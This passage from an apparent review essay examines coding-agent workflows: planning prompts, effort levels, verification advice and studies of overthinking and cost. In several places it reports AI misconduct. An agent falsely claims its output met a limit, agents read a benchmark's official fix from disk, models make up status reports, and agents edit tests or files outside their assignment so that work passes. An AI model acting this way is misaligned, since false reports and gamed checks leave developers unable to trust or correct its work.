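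4. Implement. "Write both tests and run them on the old code. Then carry out the plan. Stop if you find anything it doesn't cover." On the old code the discount test fails and the tax test passes, as they should. After the change both pass, but an older test fails because it requires the invoice module to add half a cent. The agent stops. The developer sees that this test protects the workaround and not the customer's total, and approves its removal.
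5. Review. The developer gives a different model the bug report and the finished change, and writes: "Write a test that shows a wrong amount, or say that you can't find one." The reviewer finds a problem with refunds. A customer who paid 71 cents for a 70.5-cent item gets back only 70, because rounding −70.5 up gives −70. The old code did the same, so the developer files a separate report.

The fourth prompt differs from Tane's, which includes an instruction to keep going until everything is done. An agent following that instruction might have edited the old test, or restored the workaround to make it pass.

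Few of these corrections came from the agent thinking harder. It found the workaround by reading and ruled out the checkout page by running the function. A second model found the refund problem with a test, and only a person could decide what to do about past orders. The plan showed the developer, before any edit, that the agent meant to leave the workaround in place for a while. A developer who already knew all this could have written "make the shared function round half a cent up, and remove the invoice workaround in the same change", and skipped most of the process.

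### How far to trust the reports

That shortcut suggests another explanation for many of the reported successes. Writing or annotating a plan makes the developer decide what the program should do, and a clear request might then work well without the plan. Tane's notes and the handwritten data model both record such decisions. In the controlled experiments, plans that models wrote for themselves seldom helped much, so if Tane's plans help a great deal, it is probably because of what Tane adds to them.

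An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving one agent the annotated plan, another the agent's original plan without the notes, and a third a short request that the same developer wrote after finishing the notes. None of these accounts includes such a comparison. The go-kart project comes closest to a trial, but a proper trial would randomly assign many tasks to developers working with and without a planning workflow, and keep the model the same.

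Chance can also mislead a developer who tries a technique once or twice. Luu tested "caveman mode", a popular add-on that makes a model answer very briefly and supposedly saves money. The table shows average costs for GPT-5.5 on one programming task as the number of runs increased.

| Runs | With caveman mode | Without it | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.10 | $23.10 | 48% |
| 2 | $12.45 | $40.38 | 69% |
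| 50 | $17.97 | $24.21 | 26% |

Someone who stopped after two runs would have reported more than twice the saving Luu found after 50. With caveman mode, the code was probably slightly better on this task but probably worse on two others. A developer who tries a planning prompt on a few features faces the same noise, usually without a record of what would have happened without the prompt.

Models also change while people are testing workflows. Steinberger stopped writing big specifications after moving from Claude to Codex, so we can't tell from Steinberger's account whether the specifications were ever useful or the new model made them unnecessary. Luu added a line telling agents to reread their instructions after the harness shortened the conversation. Violations fell from a few a day to one every week or two, and later the line no longer seemed necessary, but Luu can't tell whether it ever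 worked.

Finally, people are more likely to publish a workflow they like, and some of them have a stake in it. Brooker, for example, works for a company that sells a specification tool. A LessWrong commenter who spent about 80% of a project on specifications said that Claude then produced 46 API endpoints in four and a half hours, virtually free of bugs, but the commenter had recently launched a manifesto for the method. Another LessWrong writer had less success because the models had trouble sticking to the specification. Reported failures are somewhat more informative than successes, since an author who recommends a workflow has little reason to invent problems with it.

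### Where the authors agree and disagree

Every developer who describes a full workflow here still corrects the agent often. Tane annotates plans, Reehals reads each reported fault, and Steinberger interrupts agents that take too long. Even Luu, who reads little of the code, finds that agents left alone become less productive over a few days unless someone redirects them. The developers also broadly agree that a test, a second reviewer or a person should confirm an agent's statement that it has finished.

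Practitioners disagree about how much a plan should specify. Skycak, in *Most of My Coding is Now Agentic*, treats each phase like a legal document that leaves nothing to inference, and Tane's plans contain code snippets. Other developers leave out exact code changes so that the agent has room to find a better solution. The right amount of detail probably depends on whether the developer or the agent knows more. Detail helps if it records something the developer knows and the agent doesn't, but a snippet the agent wrote before reading enough code can build a mistake into the plan.

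Their advice on tests conflicts too. Dzombak's instructions call for a test before the code. Steinberger asks for tests after each feature, in the same session, and says this often exposes a bug. Luu prefers generated inputs to handwritten tests of either kind. The controlled evidence on tests written after faulty code is a reason for caution about Steinberger's order.

Practitioners differ on session length. Tane does the research, planning and implementation in one long conversation, and sees no decline once the context window is more than half full. Steinberger also prefers to continue, because a new session can spend ten minutes rereading files. Others start a new session for each phase and rely on the plan file to carry the work forward. This makes the agent depend on what the file contains, but it also lets the developer test the plan quickly by asking the new agent what it would do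 and checking whether it mentions the invoices.

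## When extra deliberation stops helping

Luu eventually stopped needing the line that told agents to reread their instructions. Many developers keep similar lines without knowing whether they still do anything. Asking an agent to deliberate more can fail to help for two reasons.

A prompt is redundant when training already produces the behaviour it is meant to elicit. If a model always searches for a function's callers before changing it, an instruction to do so won't affect how it handles the rounding bug. Deliberation is excessive when it takes more effort than it is worth, or when the agent deliberates instead of acting. An agent that has found the half-cent workaround and then compares four ways of deleting it is wasting effort by reopening a settled question. A redundant prompt can also cause excessive deliberation if a model that has already checked its work interprets the prompt as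 a request to check it again.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, measure the return as cost per success:

cost per success = average cost of a run / probability that a run succeeds

If a technique multiplies the cost by c and moves the success rate from p to q, it lowers the cost per success only when q/p is greater than c. If an agent succeeds half the time, a technique that costs 50% more must raise its success rate above 75% to lower the cost per success. If the agent already succeeds 95% of the time, even a 6% increase in cost is too much, because going from 95% to 100% is only a 5.3% improvement. This measure leaves out the damage from a wrong patch. If a patch that produces wrong invoices would cost a shop $500, spending an extra 50 cents per run on reasoning breaks even if it prevents one such failure in every 1,000 runs.

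### From a prompt to a setting

Early models often went straight to an answer unless the prompt included worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a "think" tool that only records a thought, giving the model a place to stop and reason between other tool calls, for example after a long test log. In Anthropic's tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tool and a prompt with worked examples raised success on simulated airline customer service from 37% to 57%. Without that prompt the tool helped much less, and on SWE-bench it improved results by only 1.6% on average. Anthropic later advised developers to use the model's built-in thinking instead in most cases.

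Current models learn to reason in training, and a setting controls how much they reason. Anthropic used to let developers set a token budget. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject this budget and take an effort level instead. The model then decides when to think and for how long. Developers can't turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

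According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5 thinks by default when a request has no thinking setting, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the same request without thinking. A line such as "think step by step" could therefore be redundant on Sonnet 5 even if it made a difference on Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the effort level changes more than the amount of thinking. It also influences the number of files Claude opens, the amount of checking it does, and how much of a task it completes before it goes back to the user. At higher levels, Claude often starts with a plan, and the plan is broader and deeper. Better results at higher effort therefore don't prove that more thinking helped, since the agent may also have opened the right file or run the right test.

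The same level name can mean a different amount of thinking on different models, so Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises developers to test the levels again even if they did so on Claude Fable 5.

Training can change these habits from one version to the next. The *Claude Code EAP Report*, which compares usage records for two models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 explored a codebase for 2.3 times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 before starting work. An instruction to explore first would therefore have been more useful on the older model. Opus 4.6 also thought on fewer requests (59%, down from 75%) but wrote more when it did (an average of 4,067 characters, up from 2,578), so its thinking averaged across all requests rose by about a quarter.

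### What model makers advise about checking

For its current models, Anthropic suggests ending the prompt with a request to verify the answer against stated test criteria, and reports that this reliably catches errors in code and mathematics. The one exception is Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work and checks too much when prompted to do so. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells users to delete lines such as "use a subagent to verify" and "double-check your answer". Anthropic says that deleting them saves tokens without lowering quality.

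Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives nearly the opposite advice for that model. On long tasks, it recommends telling the model to set up a way to check its work at regular intervals and to have separate agents compare the work with the specification. Anthropic finds that verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-critique. The guide also suggests prompting the model to check every claim of progress against a tool result from the session, which nearly eliminated made-up status reports in Anthropic's tests.

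The difference may come partly from the length of the work. Claude Fable 5 can run for hours or days, so an early mistake has more time to spread. The kind of check matters too, because a specification or a tool result gives the model evidence, which an instruction to "double-check your answer" doesn't provide.

OpenAI's advice for its newer models is mostly about limiting tests. *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra tests thoroughly before finishing a coding task, and that this can be more than a small change needs. It offers a prompt telling the model to run the required checks and to repeat or broaden them only after a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern.

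Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* makes the same point about instructions left over from earlier models, which needed encouragement to run tests. Provencher also thinks that requiring an agent to read a stack of documents before every edit is excessive, since GPT-6 Astra can work out what to read. But contributors to a shared project may use different models, and an instruction that holds back GPT-6 Astra may still help a smaller one.

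### What they advise about planning

Anthropic generally prefers a broad request such as "think thoroughly" to a handwritten step-by-step plan, saying that the model's own approach often produces better reasoning than the one a person would prescribe. This advice is about how to reason, not about project facts, so a developer who knows about the invoice workaround should still mention it.

Some of Anthropic's prompts are meant to reduce deliberation. Claude Opus 4.6 explores more at the start than earlier models and sometimes thinks at length. If this becomes a problem, Anthropic suggests telling it to "choose an approach and commit to it" and to revisit the decision only when new information directly contradicts its reasoning. A similar prompt for Claude Fable 5 begins, "When you have enough information to act, act."

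For Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) offers prompts for both more and less thinking. The prompt for more thinking keeps the old phrase as an occasional adjustment, telling the model to think "carefully and step-by-step" because the problem is harder than it looks.

OpenAI's guidance on planning seems contradictory at first. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells developers to remove every instruction to communicate an upfront plan, because they can make the model stop before it has finished. But OpenAI's general advice for Codex is to plan first when a task is complex or ambiguous. The starter prompt in the GPT-5.3-Codex guide also tells the model to plan which files to read, and to use a planning tool for all but roughly the easiest quarter of tasks.

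Codex stops when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool, so a model that announces its plan in a message can end its own run. If it records the plan with a tool, the loop continues. In plan mode, the run should stop after the plan because a person is waiting to read it. The starter prompt accordingly tells the model to put plans only in the planning tool and never to finish with just a plan unless the user asked for one.

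The warning may also be partly out of date. Later in the same guide, OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex can be prompted for progress messages in the same way as its other GPT-5 models, and advises against such prompts only for earlier versions of Codex.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, its guide to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, doesn't tell developers to have the model plan first or read widely before editing. Its advice on the three relevant topics is:

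- Planning: if the model is about to end its turn with a plan or a suggested next step, it should carry out that step instead, provided it has permission.
- Reading: the model should reuse existing code where it can and "preserve the behavior its callers rely on" before it consolidates or removes anything. In the rounding example, it could follow this only by looking for the callers.
- Testing: the model should confirm that it has met the whole request, but skip new tests unless the user or project requires them, or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests miss.

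OpenAI recommends starting at medium effort, and says that higher effort can help the model persist through the final checks on long tasks.

The two companies publish few of the tests behind this advice. For example, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its more advanced models and measured no drop in its own coding tests. Anthropic doesn't give the scores or say how small a drop it could have detected, which weakens the evidence that the instructions were redundant. It also moved some of them, including those on code review and verification, into files that the agent loads when it needs them, so the result doesn't show that the model can do without those instructions.

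### A controlled test of the prompts

Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, tested the prompts directly. They gave six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5 24 small coding tasks and varied only the instructions. The main experiment includes 4,644 runs. They chose their hypotheses and measures before looking at any results.

In one task, a discount function returns the amount of the discount instead of the reduced price. The plain prompt describes the fault, names the one file the agent may change, gives the command that runs the tests, and tells the agent to stop when they pass. The other prompts add a sentence or two. The table compares the reasoning tokens the open models used on those prompts with the number they used on the plain one.

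| Added instruction | Reasoning tokens | What the extra reasoning contained |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times as many | About three approaches that the model worked out and then discarded |
| "Think very deeply" and verify the reasoning at every step | 1.6 to 2.2 times as many | More text, but typically no more hypotheses, evidence or checks |
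| Be certain beyond any doubt and keep re-verifying | 1.3 to 1.9 times as many | Repeated checks of facts that the model had already settled |

Repeating the requirements in different words added almost no overhead, so prompt length was not the cause. Demanding certainty also led agents to make about two more tool calls after the tests had passed. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times.

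None of this made the agents more successful. Weinberger and Hozez examined the several-approaches prompt most closely, using 878 runs. Agents succeeded 96.5% of the time with the plain prompt and 95.2% with the several-approaches prompt. When the two prompts gave different results on matched tasks, the plain prompt did better 26 times and the several-approaches prompt 13 times. On easy tasks, the several-approaches prompt also roughly tripled the number of runs in which the agent changed something outside its assignment.

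An early analysis suggested that comparing approaches raised success on hard tasks by 4.8 points. The gain shrank to 0.4 points when Weinberger and Hozez used one set of runs to decide which tasks were hard and another to measure the effect.

Deliberation has little chance to help with these tasks. Each involves fewer than four files, and almost none requires a choice between designs. The plain prompt already specifies where to work and how to check the result. The discount prompt also restricts the agent to one file, which would prevent it from removing the workaround in the rounding example. With success rates this high, the experiment could detect only gains of about 2.8 points or more. It provides good evidence against adding such lines to prompts for small, clear tasks, but little evidence about large or ambiguous ones.

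Telling an agent to do less can also go wrong. One prompt told agents to start with the failing test, make the smallest sufficient change and stop as soon as the tests passed. On clear tasks, agents diagnosed and tested just as well with it as without it. But when Weinberger and Hozez used an ambiguous specification, agents with this kind of prompt failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because they hadn't opened a requirements file in the project. Agents with the plain prompt passed in all five of their runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate the risk, but the cause of the failures is clear enough. An instruction to stop early should make an exception for missing information.

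Wrong information in the prompt increased deliberation too. When Weinberger and Hozez suggested that the test files were to blame, the models reasoned 4.2 times as much before their first edit and made more assumptions that the code didn't support.

Controlled tests of these prompts on the current leading models are scarce. Claude Sonnet 5 is the only closed model in the main experiment, and its reasoning text wasn't available, so the figures in the table exclude the model. George Liu reports in *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Sonnet 4.6 prompt steering benchmark* that "work harder" phrases affect Claude Sonnet 5 but make little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that result holds, newer models aren't always less sensitive to such phrases, so developers can't assume that an old one in their prompts has become harmless.

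### Overthinking and the problem of cause

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) helped make excessive deliberation a research topic. It used a language model to score 4,018 trajectories on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of interacting with its environment. Agents scored high when they planned at length without acting, took several actions without waiting for results, or gave up because they predicted a failure they had not observed.

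Agents with higher overthinking scores resolved significantly fewer issues. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as models without built-in reasoning, but their success rate fell less steeply as the score rose. In the same study, running an agent twice at low effort and submitting the attempt with the lower score resolved 27.3% of issues, almost as many as one attempt at high effort, for $800 instead of about $1,400.

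The correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. A hard bug makes an agent think longer and also makes it more likely to fail. Some of the behavior the score measures, such as giving up early, is itself close to failure. The experiment with two attempts shows that the score can help pick the better attempt, which is useful whether or not the thinking did harm.

A later experiment shows how misleading such a correlation can be. For *reasoning effort only matters without tests*, Latitude ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels. In one condition, the agent could run the tests for six bugs. In the other, which used a single bug, it had only a bug report and the source code.

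| Effort | Solved with tests | Solved without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| Medium | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| High | 18 of 18 | 1 of 13 |
| Extra high | 18 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Max | 18 of 18 | 8 of 13 |

Without tests, success was much more common at higher effort levels. But among the 13 attempts at max effort, the failures used more output tokens than the successes (medians of 10,535 and 8,282), and the longest attempt of all failed. This difference doesn't show that lowering the effort level would help, and it could easily be chance in such a small sample, but *The Danger of Overthinking* found the same pattern.

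The failed attempts correctly diagnosed the bug, in which an event handler that should run once sometimes ran twice. But they then rewrote the shared code that sends out events, which changed a return value that the hidden tests checked. The successful attempts reread the file with the handler, added a small guard there and left the shared code alone. More effort seems to have helped by limiting the change. Latitude's prompt had told the agent to change as little as possible, and the company suspects that higher effort mainly made the model follow that instruction better. Latitude hasn't tested this, and a single bug isn't enough to tell how often the pattern occurs.

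When the agent could run tests, max effort cost 1.9 times as much as low effort for the same result. Latitude concludes that giving an agent a way to check its work is better than paying for more reasoning. Test results did replace deliberation in this experiment, but the agent had the right tests, which a developer fixing a new bug may not have.

### What more effort buys

In the largest recent comparison, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on two coding-agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Higher effort often solved more tasks in total, but on Terminal-Bench every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

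Chance could account for most of these losses. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per effort level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. The results show that extra effort doesn't guarantee success on a given task, but not that it makes a model worse at particular tasks.

The costs of higher effort are much clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and each call processed the growing record of earlier ones. On Terminal-Bench, the same increase in effort multiplied the cost of tasks solved at every level by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. So the agents did not stop early enough on easy tasks to avoid the extra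 cost. Anthropic says that Claude generally doesn't inflate its work on simple tasks at higher effort, but its published cost curves are illustrations, not data.

Turning reasoning off can cost more than using a little, because too little thinking can lead an agent to take a long series of poor actions. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

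Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from the agent finding the official fix. The original benchmark leaves the project's later history, including that fix, on the agent's disk. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Studies that attribute gains from higher effort to better reasoning need to rule this out.

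Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, whether or not the checks helped. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both effort levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. GPT-5.6 Sol passed one task at low effort, but at its highest effort level it reported that its output met a numerical limit when the grader found that it didn't.

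Other measurements are more favourable to extra effort. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 produced a perfect result on its first try in 5 of 18 runs at high effort and 16 of 18 at extra high. The median cost rose by only 9% to 29%, depending on the setup. The average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42, so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the benefit. A developer who has to correct every imperfect run would notice the difference, though the study is observational.

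The gain from extra deliberation depends on how much room there is to improve. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two tasks and found the same scores at every level, though one task cost 2.3 times as much at the highest level as at the lowest. The model already had full marks on both tasks at the default level, so higher effort couldn't have raised its scores. In a separate test on harder SWE-bench tasks, Weinberger and Hozez found that more effort improved success for some combinations of model and task and only added cost for others.

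The harness also affects how much a model deliberates. In the setup that Weinberger and Hozez tested, DeepSeek Harness, a framework for running agents, applied aggressive reasoning to every request. Controlling the effort level cut Claude Sonnet 5's average cost by 75%, and the model still solved all 15 runs. In Claude Code, the same control saved about 19%. A developer may therefore be paying for a lot of deliberation that they didn't ask for in the prompt.

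### Choosing a level

Anthropic recommends starting with a model's default effort level and looking at how it fails. Before changing the effort level or the model, it advises checking whether the prompt was too vague or left something out. It suggests raising the effort if the agent skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and switching to a more capable model if the agent had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. The advice to switch models agrees with the PAUSE experiment, in which a stronger model's plan rescued many failed runs and a second look by the same model rescued few.

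Anthropic recommends extra high effort for most coding with Claude Opus 4.7 and warns that max effort brings diminishing returns and more overthinking. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 start at high effort instead.

According to Sun and colleagues, models aren't good at choosing a level from a task's description. They got better results by starting at the lowest level and moving up only when a check showed that the attempt had failed. This did at least as well as always using the highest level for every model and benchmark, and it cost less for most of the closed models.

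The rule has two advantages over a single high-effort attempt. It allows several tries, and it has a check that identifies failures. In ordinary work the check may be much weaker. For example, a test of the checkout page alone would accept the patch that fixes only the symptom, so the agent would never move up from the lowest level.
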